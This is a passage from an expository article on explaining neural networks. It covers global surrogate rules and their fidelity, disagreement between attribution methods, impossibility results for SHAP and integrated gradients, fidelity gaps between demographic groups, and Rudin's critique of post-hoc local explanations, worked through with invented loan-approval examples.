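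Lundberg and colleagues address the problem by also assigning contributions to pairs of features. In the table above, A and B would each get 0 on their own, and the pair would get +4 or −4. This makes explanations much longer, since 79 features form 3,081 pairs.

Another solution is to divide the inputs into regions, within which a feature is more likely to have a consistent effect. *GRANITE* (2026) searches for regions where different explanations agree, and Pandora does something similar for errors by building a separate tree for each topic.

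### Association is enough

Trees and rules fitted to outputs or errors rely on association. Suppose that the photographs of purses without a buckle are also the ones without a strap. Once an error tree has tested for buckles, a test for straps adds nothing, so the tree omits it. If the analyst removes the buckle feature and refits the tree, a strap test takes its place with the same error rates. Nushi and colleagues point out that such trees are not unique, and suggest leaving features out to see which others appear. Refitting the tree cannot show whether the missing buckle or the missing strap causes the errors, but editing one of them out of a photograph and running the network again could.

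Matching a model's outputs doesn't ensure matching its features either. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* tested rules on 30 datasets against random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. The rules agreed well with the models' outputs on new data, with an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82 to 0.83. The study then compared the features in each rule with the same number of top-ranked features from the model. The number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists averaged only 0.18 to 0.25. These averages are low partly because the measure is harsh, since it can only be 0 or 1 for a rule with one feature.

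Using the model's own feature ranking to build the rules raised the overlap to between 0.68 and 0.76 but reduced agreement on outputs. Much of that gain is automatic, since the same ranking is used to judge the rules.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a similar gap between pairs of models that made the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of their three most important features, and 8.0% had none in common. For some people in a census dataset, sex was among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for a boosted tree model. An audit for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that made the same prediction.

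Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most local methods, including all those based on gradients, also measure association. The warning is fair for causes in the world, such as whether losing weight would lower a person's risk of death, but it seems too strong for causes within the network, because gradients show the effect of small edits to the input.

Association is enough for some purposes, though. An engineer can find more photographs like the failures by searching for purses without buckles, even if the missing buckle doesn't cause the failures. But to repair the network, the engineer needs to know whether the buckle itself affects the prediction.

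### The local explanations being merged are right

Zhang's tree, GIRP, CFIRE and the other methods that merge local explanations inherit any mistakes in them. One reason for concern is the *disagreement problem*, in which different methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

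Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- **Rank agreement** counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both.
- **Sign agreement** counts it only if it has the same direction in both.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and direction.

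Suppose one explanation lists head (+), wings (+), feet (−) and tail (+), in that order, and another lists head (+), feet (−), wings (−) and beak (+). Feature agreement is 3/4, sign agreement is 2/4, and rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 1/4. The remaining measures compare how two explanations order a chosen set of features, either with a rank correlation or by counting the pairs of features that both put in the same order.

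A comparison of six explanation methods covered tabular, text and image data. On COMPAS, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but it was measured on the top five of the seven features, where any two lists share at least three and random lists would agree on 71% on average. On news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

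For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions of an image. For single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001.

Explanations that disagree may all be correct, because the methods may measure different things. For the score 2x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1, the gradients measure how fast the score changes with each feature. They are 2 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. Multiplying each gradient by its input measures how much each feature adds to the score compared with an input of zero. The products are 0.2 and 1, so x₂ ranks first.

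Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to such choices, including how a method treats absent features. Suppose half of the photographs given to the earlier network, which depends only on feathers, have both a beak and feathers, and the rest have neither. The network scores 1 with feathers and 0 without. If the method replaces an absent feature with values from other photographs, regardless of what else is in this one, the Shapley values for a photograph with both are 0.5 for feathers and 0 for the beak. If it estimates the absent feature from the ones present, each gets 0.25, because a beak implies feathers. The first method shows what the network uses, but it requires running the network on beaks without feathers, which never occur in the data. Sarpong and Commey therefore want studies to report these choices along with the results.

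Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove they are accurate either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that these methods agree more. But *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods can agree and all be wrong, and that changing a single method's settings can change its explanations.

### What the impossibility results rule out

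Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular methods can't reliably answer a natural question, which is how the output would change if a feature changed. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to f(x) − average of f over a baseline, where x is the input and the baseline is a chosen set of comparison inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

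Shapley-based explanations (SHAP) and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also requires that the feature vary continuously around x and that the baseline include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

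Suppose a user has to decide from the contributions alone whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let s be the probability of a correct answer for the hardest rising model and t the same for the hardest falling model. The theorem states that

s + t ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves s = t = 0.5, so the contributions guarantee nothing better than guessing. This is because the contribution, in the blood pressure example, is the patient's estimated risk minus the average estimate. Changing the model's estimates for very different blood pressures changes that average, and so the contribution, without affecting how the model behaves near the patient. The class therefore contains a model for every combination of behaviour near x and contribution.

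The contributions can still be calculated correctly, and explanation methods can still work in some cases. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients also correctly show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. The theorem doesn't cover the weights in Zhang's tree, because they are gradients and their contributions don't add up to a difference from a fixed baseline, but it does cover exact versions of two of the three explainers used with CFIRE.

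The theorem is about the hardest models, but trained networks might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten networks for each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the results with what the contributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better in some tests on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat chance. The image tests used single pixels, so they show less about methods that explain images by regions or filters.

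*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has a different impossibility result, which applies to simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also shows that assigning contributions to groups of features can avoid the problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the network and then running it many times to find the answer. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a network responds to a small change in any of ten pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This estimate assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change, and the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together.

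### How the choice of explainer changes the rules

Müller and colleagues measured how disagreement affects a global summary by running CFIRE separately with KernelSHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. They counted a network's rules as adequate if every class had a rule and precision was better than chance. CFIRE failed to produce adequate rules for 95 of the 700 networks with KernelSHAP, 50 with LIME and 26 with integrated gradients. Choosing the best of the three for each network reduced the failures to 13.

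No explainer was best on every dataset. On a dataset of radar signals, CFIRE produced adequate rules for 88% of the networks when it used integrated gradients, but for only 2% when it used KernelSHAP. On a dataset of wines, integrated gradients gave an average F-score of 0.40, compared with 0.66 for KernelSHAP and 0.70 for LIME.

CFIRE chooses between explainers by how accurately their rules match the network's outputs, which can't settle which features the network uses. For one network trained on the blood donor records, both sets of rules had F-scores of about 0.90:

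| Explainer | No further donation if | Another donation if |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Amount given is 250 to 4,250 | Last donation was 1 to 4 months ago and amount is 1,250 to 8,500 |
| Integrated gradients | Last donation was up to 23 months ago and first was 2 to 98 months ago | Amount is 4,625 to 8,500 |

### Omissions and false statements

Some of these failures leave a summary incomplete, but its remaining statements are still true. Ignoring rare patterns and ranking features one at a time usually have this effect. For example, a rule about wings can be correct for the photographs it covers even if the analyst never finds the watermark. Dropping small contributions has a similar effect until their total is large enough to change the output. A summary based on the remaining features can then give the wrong reason for the output, as in the spam example.

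Averaging a feature's effects makes a summary less precise if the effects differ in size, but false if they differ in direction. In the table of A and B, for example, the average of 0 is wrong for every input. The same applies to treating a feature as if it had one meaning everywhere. A tree's error rates can be accurate even if a missing buckle is only associated with the errors and doesn't cause them.

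If the local explanations are wrong, the summary is wrong about why the network gives its outputs, even if the rules predict those outputs well. For the blood donors, the F-scores give almost no reason to prefer one set of rules over another. Changing only the date of a donor's first donation and running the network again would at least show whether the network uses that feature.

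## Why a global summary can be wrong about some cases and still be useful

Even a summary that names the right features can be wrong about particular inputs, as the surrogate tree for the bird classifier is for 16 of 200 photographs. The argument for using such a tree anyway has four premises:

1. A global summary is a claim about a population of inputs, such as all the photographs a classifier will receive.
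2. A claim about a population is true or false of averages or rates.
3. A mistake about one input therefore matters only as far as it changes those averages or rates.
4. People use global summaries for decisions about populations, such as which data to collect or which weakness to fix first.

If all four premises hold and the tree's rates are roughly right, the 16 mismatches do no harm. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has objected that an explanation without perfect fidelity must be wrong about some inputs, but this argument already allows for such errors. However, each of the premises has exceptions.

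### Rates and rules without exceptions

Some global explanations have nothing to do with rates. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, studied conditions that every input must meet to get a certain label. A condition is a *global necessary reason* for a class if

for every input x, if the classifier assigns x to the class, then x meets the condition.

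The claim that being male is a necessary reason for getting a loan means that the classifier refuses every woman, whatever her income. One approved woman among a million applicants would make the claim false.

A claim that a condition is necessary for a label is useful because it has no exceptions. Anyone who wants to avoid an undesirable label can do so by failing the condition, and even a few exceptions would remove that guarantee. But a claim with exceptions can still be stated as a rate. An auditor would probably be as worried to learn that 99.9% of approved applicants are men as to learn that all of them are.

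The rules in a surrogate tree are worded as if they had no exceptions. "If wings, then 'bird'" is false as worded, and becomes true only when the analyst adds that its precision is 95%. The argument for accepting a summary that is wrong about some cases therefore applies only if the summary reports the precision of its rules.

### Relevance for one input and on average

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define the difference between single inputs and averages precisely. They explain a classifier f with a small set K of features. Take an input x, and let z be a random input that has the same values as x for the features in K. Then

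local relevance of K at x = probability that f(z) = f(x)

global relevance of K = average of the local relevance over random inputs x.

Suppose a network refuses loans to all applicants with low incomes, who make up 80% of the total. It approves applicants with high incomes only if their debts are low, which is true of half of them. Let K contain only income. Any two applicants with low incomes get the same decision, so the local relevance for them is 1.0. Two random applicants with high incomes get the same decision half the time, so for them it is 0.5. The global relevance is

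0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The average of 0.9 is correct, but it doesn't show that income alone predicts the decisions on high-income applicants no better than a coin toss. A very different network could also average 0.9. If 94.7% of the applicants at every income level got one decision and 5.3% got the other, the local relevance would be about 0.95 for most applicants and 0.05 for the rest.

The average also depends on the population. If the share of applicants with high incomes rose from 20% to 60%, the global relevance of income would fall from 0.9 to 0.7 even if the network did not change. A value measured on last year's applicants could therefore be wrong for this year's.

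Global relevance is also different from the fidelity of a tree. Suppose the network gives one decision to a share p of the applicants in a group and the other decision to the rest. A tree that predicts the more common decision has a fidelity of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The relevance is the chance that two random applicants from the group get the same decision, which is

p² + (1 − p)².

For p = 0.9, fidelity is 90% and relevance is 0.82. Koriche and Bounia stress that their explanation is a set of features, not a rule. For a network trained on tic-tac-toe boards, the best set of three squares was the centre and two corners, with a relevance of about 0.67. This identifies the squares that matter most, but not which contents of those squares lead to which output.

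### When mistakes cancel

Mistakes about single inputs can cancel only if they go in different directions. The surrogate tree labels 13 photographs "bird" that the network doesn't, and fails to label 3 "bird" that the network does. These mistakes partly cancel, leaving 10 extra "bird" labels, so someone who used the tree to estimate how often the network answers "bird" would get 55% instead of 50%. Fidelity counts all 16 mismatches regardless of direction. Zhang and colleagues' fit score likewise counts both overstatements and understatements, which may cancel in their part errors.

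How much cancels in an average depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose an analyst estimates a feature's contribution for 2,500 inputs, and each estimate has an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the average then has a standard deviation of

0.5 / √2,500 = 0.01.

If every estimate is 0.1 too high, the average is also 0.1 too high, even with 2.5 million inputs.

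The errors of a tree are usually not independent, because all the inputs in a leaf get the same answer. Suppose 2,500 inputs fall into 25 leaves of 100, and the inputs in each leaf share one error. Then there are only 25 independent errors, and the standard deviation of the average error is 0.5 / √25 = 0.1, ten times the 0.01 it would be if all 2,500 errors were independent.

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, made use of this kind of cancelling to compute local explanations. Because accurate Shapley values are slow to compute, they made cheap, noisy estimates for many photographs and trained a second network to predict the values from the photograph. If the estimates are right on average, then

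true error = training error − noise,

where each error is an average squared distance and "noise" is the variance of the estimates. The noise is a constant, so it doesn't change which model is best, although it slows training. If the estimates have a bias, a model that learns them as well as possible still has an error equal to the squared bias.

The experiments fit this analysis. On photographs divided into 196 patches, the second network's explanations were closer to the accurate Shapley values than the estimates it had learned from were. They were about as good as estimates made with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per photograph, roughly ten times as many as the training estimates used. The results were poor with SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias. A general model can therefore be more accurate about single inputs than the estimates it was trained on, but only if those estimates don't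 share an error.

Cancelling matters in fairness audits too. An auditor who can't inspect a network may use a surrogate to compare how often two groups get a favourable decision. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved that the surrogate misstates the gap between the groups by exactly the difference between its average signed errors in each. In this invented example, the applicants include equal numbers of men and women:

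| Model | Fidelity, men | Fidelity, women | Approves men | Approves women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | – | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Surrogate A | 90% | 90% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Surrogate B | 100% | 92% | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

In each group, surrogate A mistakenly approves as many people as it mistakenly refuses. All of surrogate B's mistakes are approvals of women whom the network refuses. Surrogate B has higher overall fidelity, 96% compared with 90%, but it understates the gap in approval rates by 8 points. Here the auditor needs to check the signed errors in each group, because choosing by overall fidelity would select the wrong surrogate.

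### Decisions about groups

Many decisions need only a rough idea of how often each kind of error occurs. Suppose an error tree attributes 120 of a network's errors to photographs taken at night and 50 to blurred ones. If 30 of the 120 should have been counted with the blurred photographs, night photographs would still account for more errors, 90 compared with 80. The rule about purses without buckles is useful in the same way.

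But a correct rate can also lead to a bad decision. Yao and colleagues describe several ways in which a single model of a mixed population hides what happens inside it. A large group can dominate the fit, a few extreme cases can distort it, or a trend in the whole population can reverse within every subgroup. The reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Here is an invented example, with the number of loans that a network approves:

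| Loan | With a guarantor | Without a guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Large | 360 of 900 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

A tree that tests only for a guarantor would report the bottom row, and both of its rates would be correct. But applicants with a guarantor do better for loans of either size, and do worse overall because most of them want large loans. A developer who saw only the overall rates might conclude that the network penalises guarantors and retrain it to stop. The tree must also test loan size before its rates can guide the repair.

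People also use global summaries for decisions about individuals. Balagopalan and colleagues note that a surrogate can replace the model it imitates or explain that model's individual predictions. If a bank uses a surrogate tree to tell an applicant why the network refused a loan, the premise about populations no longer applies. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated people making decisions with the help of explanations and found that larger differences in fidelity between groups may make decisions less accurate for some groups than for others.

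### Where the tolerance ends

Suppose a tree matches a network on 950 of 1,000 inputs, and all 50 mismatches fall in one group of 80. The tree's fidelity is 95% overall, 100% on the 920 inputs outside that group, and 37.5% (30 of 80) inside it. If there are only two labels, a reader would predict the network's output in that group more accurately by assuming the opposite of what the tree predicts.

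An overall fidelity of 95% allows nothing worse for a group of this size. If F is the overall fidelity and s is the group's share of the inputs, the fidelity in the group can be as low as

1 − (1 − F) / s,

or zero if this is negative. Here it is 1 − 0.05/0.08 = 0.375. In a group that makes up 5% of the inputs or less, the tree could be wrong every time. To guarantee 90% fidelity in every possible group of 80, the tree would need an overall fidelity of 99.2%.

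Balagopalan and colleagues measured such gaps in four datasets, using decision trees and another type of simple model as surrogates. The largest gaps were in law students' records, where a neural network predicted who would pass the bar exam. The tree's fidelity for the worst-served of five racial groups was 11.5 percentage points below its average. For trees that imitated neural networks on the other three datasets, which covered income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, the shortfall was only 0.9 to 1.1 points. A high average therefore often described every group fairly well, but the average alone could not show which groups it described poorly, and the group with the worst explanations was not always a minority.

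The natural solution is to report fidelity for each group and split the tree further where fidelity is low. In the example with 1,000 inputs, adding a test that separates the 80 from the rest would allow separate rules for them. Rebalancing the data is less reliable. Balagopalan and colleagues repeated examples from smaller groups until all groups were the same size, then refitted the trees. This did not consistently reduce the fidelity gaps between groups, and it made one substantially larger.

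Reporting by group requires knowing which groups to check. An analyst can search for them by fitting an error tree to the surrogate's mismatches with the network, which doesn't require true labels. Small groups are harder to assess because their estimates are less precise. With 80 inputs, the estimate of 37.5% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but with 8 inputs it would be about 17. Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations of attributes, such as sex and race together, because they were concerned about sample sizes. Each further split also makes the tree longer and eventually too long to read.

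### Which explanations a computer can find

Another argument for global explanations is that good ones can be easier to compute. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) looked for small sets of features whose relevance reaches a chosen threshold. They proved that adding a feature to a set never lowers the set's global relevance but can lower its local relevance.

Suppose a network outputs "yes" if exactly one of two features, A and B, is present, and "no" otherwise. Each feature is independently present in 10% of inputs. The table gives the relevance of three sets. The local figures are for an input that has both features.

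| Features in the set | Local relevance | Global relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network outputs "no" for this input, as it does for 82% of all inputs. Among inputs with A, however, it outputs "no" only for the 10% that also have B. The local relevance therefore falls before it rises. The global relevance cannot fall, because splitting a group never lowers the average of p² + (1 − p)².

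This affects a simple search that starts with all the features and keeps removing the least useful one as long as the relevance stays above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the goal is to explain the input with both features. Removing either A or B lowers the local relevance to 0.10, so the search stops with both and misses the empty set, which has a relevance of 0.82. With global relevance, the search can't fail in this way, because if no single feature can be removed, no group of features can be either.

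Bassan and colleagues proved that when global relevance is measured on a fixed dataset, this search takes *polynomial time* for any model that runs quickly. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The matching local problem is *NP-hard* for neural networks, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

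The search finds a set from which no more features can be removed, but a smaller set might exist. If the features are independent, a search that adds features one at a time finds a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. The factor depends on the dataset and on how the features interact, so it may not be small. For the local version, no efficient method can guarantee any bounded factor, even if the dataset contains a single input.

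Koriche and Bounia object that a fixed dataset covers very few of the inputs a network could receive. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible inputs, and 1,000 records cover less than 0.1% of them. They instead assume that every combination of values can occur and that the features are independent. Their method runs the network on many chosen inputs and looks for the set of at most k features with the highest global relevance. With probability at least 1 − δ, that set's relevance is within ε of the highest possible. For d features with up to c values each, the running time is polynomial in d, (ck/ε)^k and ln(1/δ), so it grows quickly with k.

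The method relies on writing the network's output, +1 or −1, as a weighted sum of terms that each depend on one feature or on a combination. The global relevance of K is then

(1 + W) / 2,

where W is the sum of the squared weights of the terms that use only features in K. If A and B in the example above are each present in half of the inputs, the output is a single term for the pair, apart from its sign, so the pair has W = 1 and either feature alone has W = 0. A search that adds one feature at a time therefore misses them, as Barlow's ranking would. In tests with hidden patterns of this kind, Koriche and Bounia's method found the best set in all 130 runs, and the one-at-a-time search did so in 7 of 120.

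The difference was much smaller for neural networks trained on nine real datasets. The new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and the one-at-a-time search found it in 211. In the runs reported in detail, the one-at-a-time search never fell more than 0.018 short of the best relevance. It took less than a second, while the new method took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features. The guarantee was weak in practice. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, although global relevance with two labels can only range from 0.5 to 1, and they used a hundredth of the samples that their proof requires. At these settings, the small gaps in the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

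Whether a global explanation is easier to find than a local one depends on the model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied sets of features that determine the output with certainty. For neural networks and decision trees, the smallest such set is easier to find globally, because there is only one minimal global set, whereas a single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sets. For linear classifiers, the smallest local set is easier to find. It takes polynomial time because each feature's exact contribution to the prediction is known, while the global problem is as hard as any in coNP and so almost certainly has no efficient general solution. Computing a set's relevance, the share of inputs that keep their output when the set is fixed, is equally hard locally and globally for all the models they studied. Calautti and colleagues found that even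 checking a global necessary reason for a neural network is as hard as any problem in coNP.

The exact global set is often not very useful, because it must contain every feature that ever affects the output, which may be nearly all of them. A set that allows some exceptions can be shorter.

All these results about relevance concern sets of features and depend on the assumed distribution of inputs. They don't show that an accurate tree is easy to fit, since a tree also has to predict which output goes with which values. A set with high average relevance also may not be useful for every input. In the loan example, income is the best single feature, with a global relevance of 0.9 against 0.84 for debts. A search for the best single feature would correctly return income, even though income cannot explain why the network approves one high-income applicant and refuses another.

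## Why an explanation of one prediction has to be right about that prediction

Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel in a global summary because it covers many inputs, but a local explanation covers only one, so no other inputs can offset an error. The person who receives a local explanation usually acts on that same case, for example by contesting a refusal or overriding a diagnosis. A mistake that would barely change a global summary's fidelity can therefore make a local explanation useless or harmful.

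Suppose a bank's network refuses anyone who has debts above 10,000, or who earns less than 30,000 and has no guarantor. It approves all other applicants. A surrogate of this network contains the rule "if income is below 30,000, then refuse".

| Applicants | Number | Network's decision | What the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, no guarantor, small debts | 900 | Refuse | Decision and reason |
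| Low income, guarantor, large debts | 40 | Refuse | Decision only |
| Low income, guarantor, small debts | 60 | Approve | Neither |
| High income, large debts | 60 | Refuse | Nothing, because it doesn't cover them |

The rule covers 1,000 applicants and matches the network on 940 of them, so its precision is 94%. It also gives a real reason for 900 of the network's 1,000 refusals. A manager can use the rule to understand why the bank turns so many people away.

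One of the 40 applicants in the second row earns 28,000, has a guarantor and owes 12,000. The bank gives her the rule as the explanation for her refusal. The rule looks correct, because she meets its condition and the network did refuse her. She takes on extra work, earns 31,000 the next year, applies again and is refused again. The rule works for 900 other people, but it misled her, since repaying 2,000 of her debts would have been enough to get her accepted.

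### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explanations of this type in general. By an explanation she means a surrogate for a *black box*, a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. Her argument has four steps:

1. An explanation can't match the black box on every input. If it did, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original.
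2. It is therefore wrong about some inputs. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time.
3. Someone who receives an explanation can't know whether it is one of the wrong ones.
4. That person therefore can't trust the explanation, or the black box behind it.

She recommends using models that people can read directly. For example, she reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that requires more than 130 factors.

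An explanation can match the black box, so the claim that none can is too strong. The 12,802 rules for the Adult Income network match it on every input, although hardly anyone could read them all. A local explanation also doesn't need to match the network on inputs other than the one it explains. "Debts above 10,000 always lead to refusal" is exactly true of the bank's network, accounts for the applicant's refusal and is much shorter than the network.

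A wrong explanation is easier to spot when it gets the decision wrong. The 60 applicants in the third row would notice at once that the rule is wrong about them, because the bank approved their loans. More generally, running the network once on an input shows whether a surrogate matches its output for that input. The 40 applicants with large debts would have no such warning, because the rule predicts their decision correctly but gives the wrong reason for it.

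Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them, and this argument is more damaging for local explanations. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate COMPAS well even if COMPAS doesn't use race itself. Telling a defendant that his score is high because of his race could then be false, even if the imitation matches the scores closely.

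### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's argument is much weaker against summaries that people use to find patterns. An analyst who wants to know which kind of refusal is most common doesn't need to know which individual applicants the rule gets wrong. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. "The network refuses 94% of applicants with low incomes" is true of the bank, and it becomes misleading only when the bank gives it to one applicant as the reason for her refusal.

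*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends incomplete local explanations as a source of hypotheses that scientists can test and as a way to find unusual cases. Mistakes do less harm here, because a researcher who tests a false hypothesis wastes an experiment, whereas the loan applicant lost a year. But the paper also calls for systematic validation, so it doesn't support acting on unchecked explanations.

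*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can help doctors even if it doesn't replicate the system's reasoning. It cites a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they saw heat maps. They were also more likely to follow the system's correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones. The paper also cites an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how changing the input would change a model's output, which is what the loan applicant needed to know.

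The evidence is mixed, though. Hatherley and colleagues also mention studies in which explanations made people rely on a system less critically, or made people and AI together perform worse than they did without explanations.

The gain of 4.7 points is also an average over many scans. It can justify a hospital's decision to show heat maps, but it doesn't establish that any one patient's map is right. This defence accepts some wrong maps for the sake of a better average, which is how people justify global summaries, but a doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis because of a wrong map still harms that patient.

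### Strict and loose standards

An explanation of one prediction can be right in a stricter or looser sense:

- A **sufficient reason** is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever the values of the other features. For the loan applicant, debts of 12,000 are a sufficient reason for refusal.
- An **anchor** is a rule that covers the input and has a precision above a chosen threshold, such as 90%.
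- A **neighbourhood fit** is a simple model, often a weighted sum, that imitates the network on inputs similar to the one in question. LIME produces explanations of this type.

The misleading income rule qualifies as an anchor for the loan applicant because it covers her and has 94% precision. It isn't a sufficient reason, because the network approves 60 of the people it covers. Even for the 900 applicants without a guarantor, income alone isn't a sufficient reason. Someone who received only the income rule also wouldn't learn that finding a guarantor would have led to approval too.

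The problem with sufficient reasons is their length. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whose loan was approved. Guaranteeing the approval might take six facts, including the age of her account, her citizenship and her time in employment. An explanation with only two facts, an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%, might hold for 98% of the applicants who share them. The shorter explanation is easier to understand, and the reader knows that it fails for the other 2%.

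A search for an anchor adds conditions until the precision passes the threshold. The search can always succeed by including every feature, but the resulting rule may be long.

Unlike a weighted sum, sets of features and rules also don't show how much each feature raises or lowers the output. In another example from Koriche and colleagues, an applicant is offered an interest rate of 8%. Her low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and her short credit history contributes +11. These add up to exactly 8 because their method requires the explanation to reproduce the network's output for the input being explained. Koriche and colleagues call this requirement *anchoring*, which is unrelated to anchors. LIME doesn't have this requirement.

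### When a better fit explains the prediction worse

Koriche and colleagues compare two ways of measuring the error of a weighted sum w. Let x be the input to be explained and f the network, with an output of −1 for "refuse" and +1 for "approve". Then

fit error = average of (w·z − f(z))² / 4 over inputs z near x

relevance error = average of (f(z) − f(x))² / 4 over the nearby z for which w·z = w·x.

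The explanation can't distinguish x from any neighbour z for which w·z = w·x. If the network has only two outputs, the relevance error is the share of those neighbours whose output differs from x's.

For the refused loan applicant, suppose 100 similar applicants fall into these groups:

- 10 have low incomes and large debts, and the network refuses them all.
- 40 have low incomes and small debts, and the network refuses the 20 without a guarantor.
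- 50 have high incomes and small debts, and the network approves them all.

The table compares two sums, one using only income and a constant, the other using only debts and a constant. The income version has the best possible fit, and the debts version has the best fit that reproduces the applicant's refusal exactly.

| Feature used | Value for the applicant (network: −1) | Fit error | Relevance error |
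|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.40 (20 of 50 approved) |
| Debts | −1 | 0.16 | 0 (0 of 10 approved) |

Income fits the neighbourhood better because it separates 50 approved applicants from the rest, so a method that only minimises the fit error would choose it. But the network approves 40% of the applicants with low incomes, so income doesn't determine its decision on this applicant, whereas her debts do.

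Koriche and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They trained a small neural network on each of 16 datasets and explained ten predictions per dataset, with at most five nonzero weights per explanation. They compared LIME with a solver that had up to two minutes to find the best fit that satisfies anchoring. On new samples from the neighbourhoods, LIME had the lower fit error on 14 datasets. It had the higher relevance error on 15, and the two methods tied on the other. Here are four of the datasets:

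| Dataset | Fit error: LIME | Fit error: solver | Relevance error: LIME | Relevance error: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| COMPAS | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Heart Disease | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.124 | 0.070 |
| Speed Dating | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.196 |

LIME's advantage in fit increased with its error in reproducing the network's output, with a correlation of 0.92. Collecting more data didn't help LIME. On all four datasets used for this test, the solver had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

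A short proof shows why anchoring matters. In these neighbourhoods, each feature keeps its value from x with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−σ)), where a larger σ means a tighter neighbourhood. If the explanation uses k features, the neighbours it can't distinguish from x make up at least a fraction (1 / (1 + e^(−σ)))^k of the whole. The average error within any part of the neighbourhood is at most the overall average divided by that part's share. With anchoring, the explanation gives each of these neighbours the value f(x), so its fit error on them is exactly the relevance error. Therefore

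relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fit error.

The experiments use σ = 1 and k = 5, which makes the factor 4.79. Without anchoring, the explanation doesn't give these neighbours the value f(x), and the proof fails. On one dataset, LIME's relevance error was 5.22 times its fit error.

The comparison is limited because Koriche and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings and judged it by a measure it wasn't designed for. The results also varied a lot between the ten predictions for each dataset, so the consistent direction across datasets is more convincing than any single difference.

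### Local explanations are approximations too

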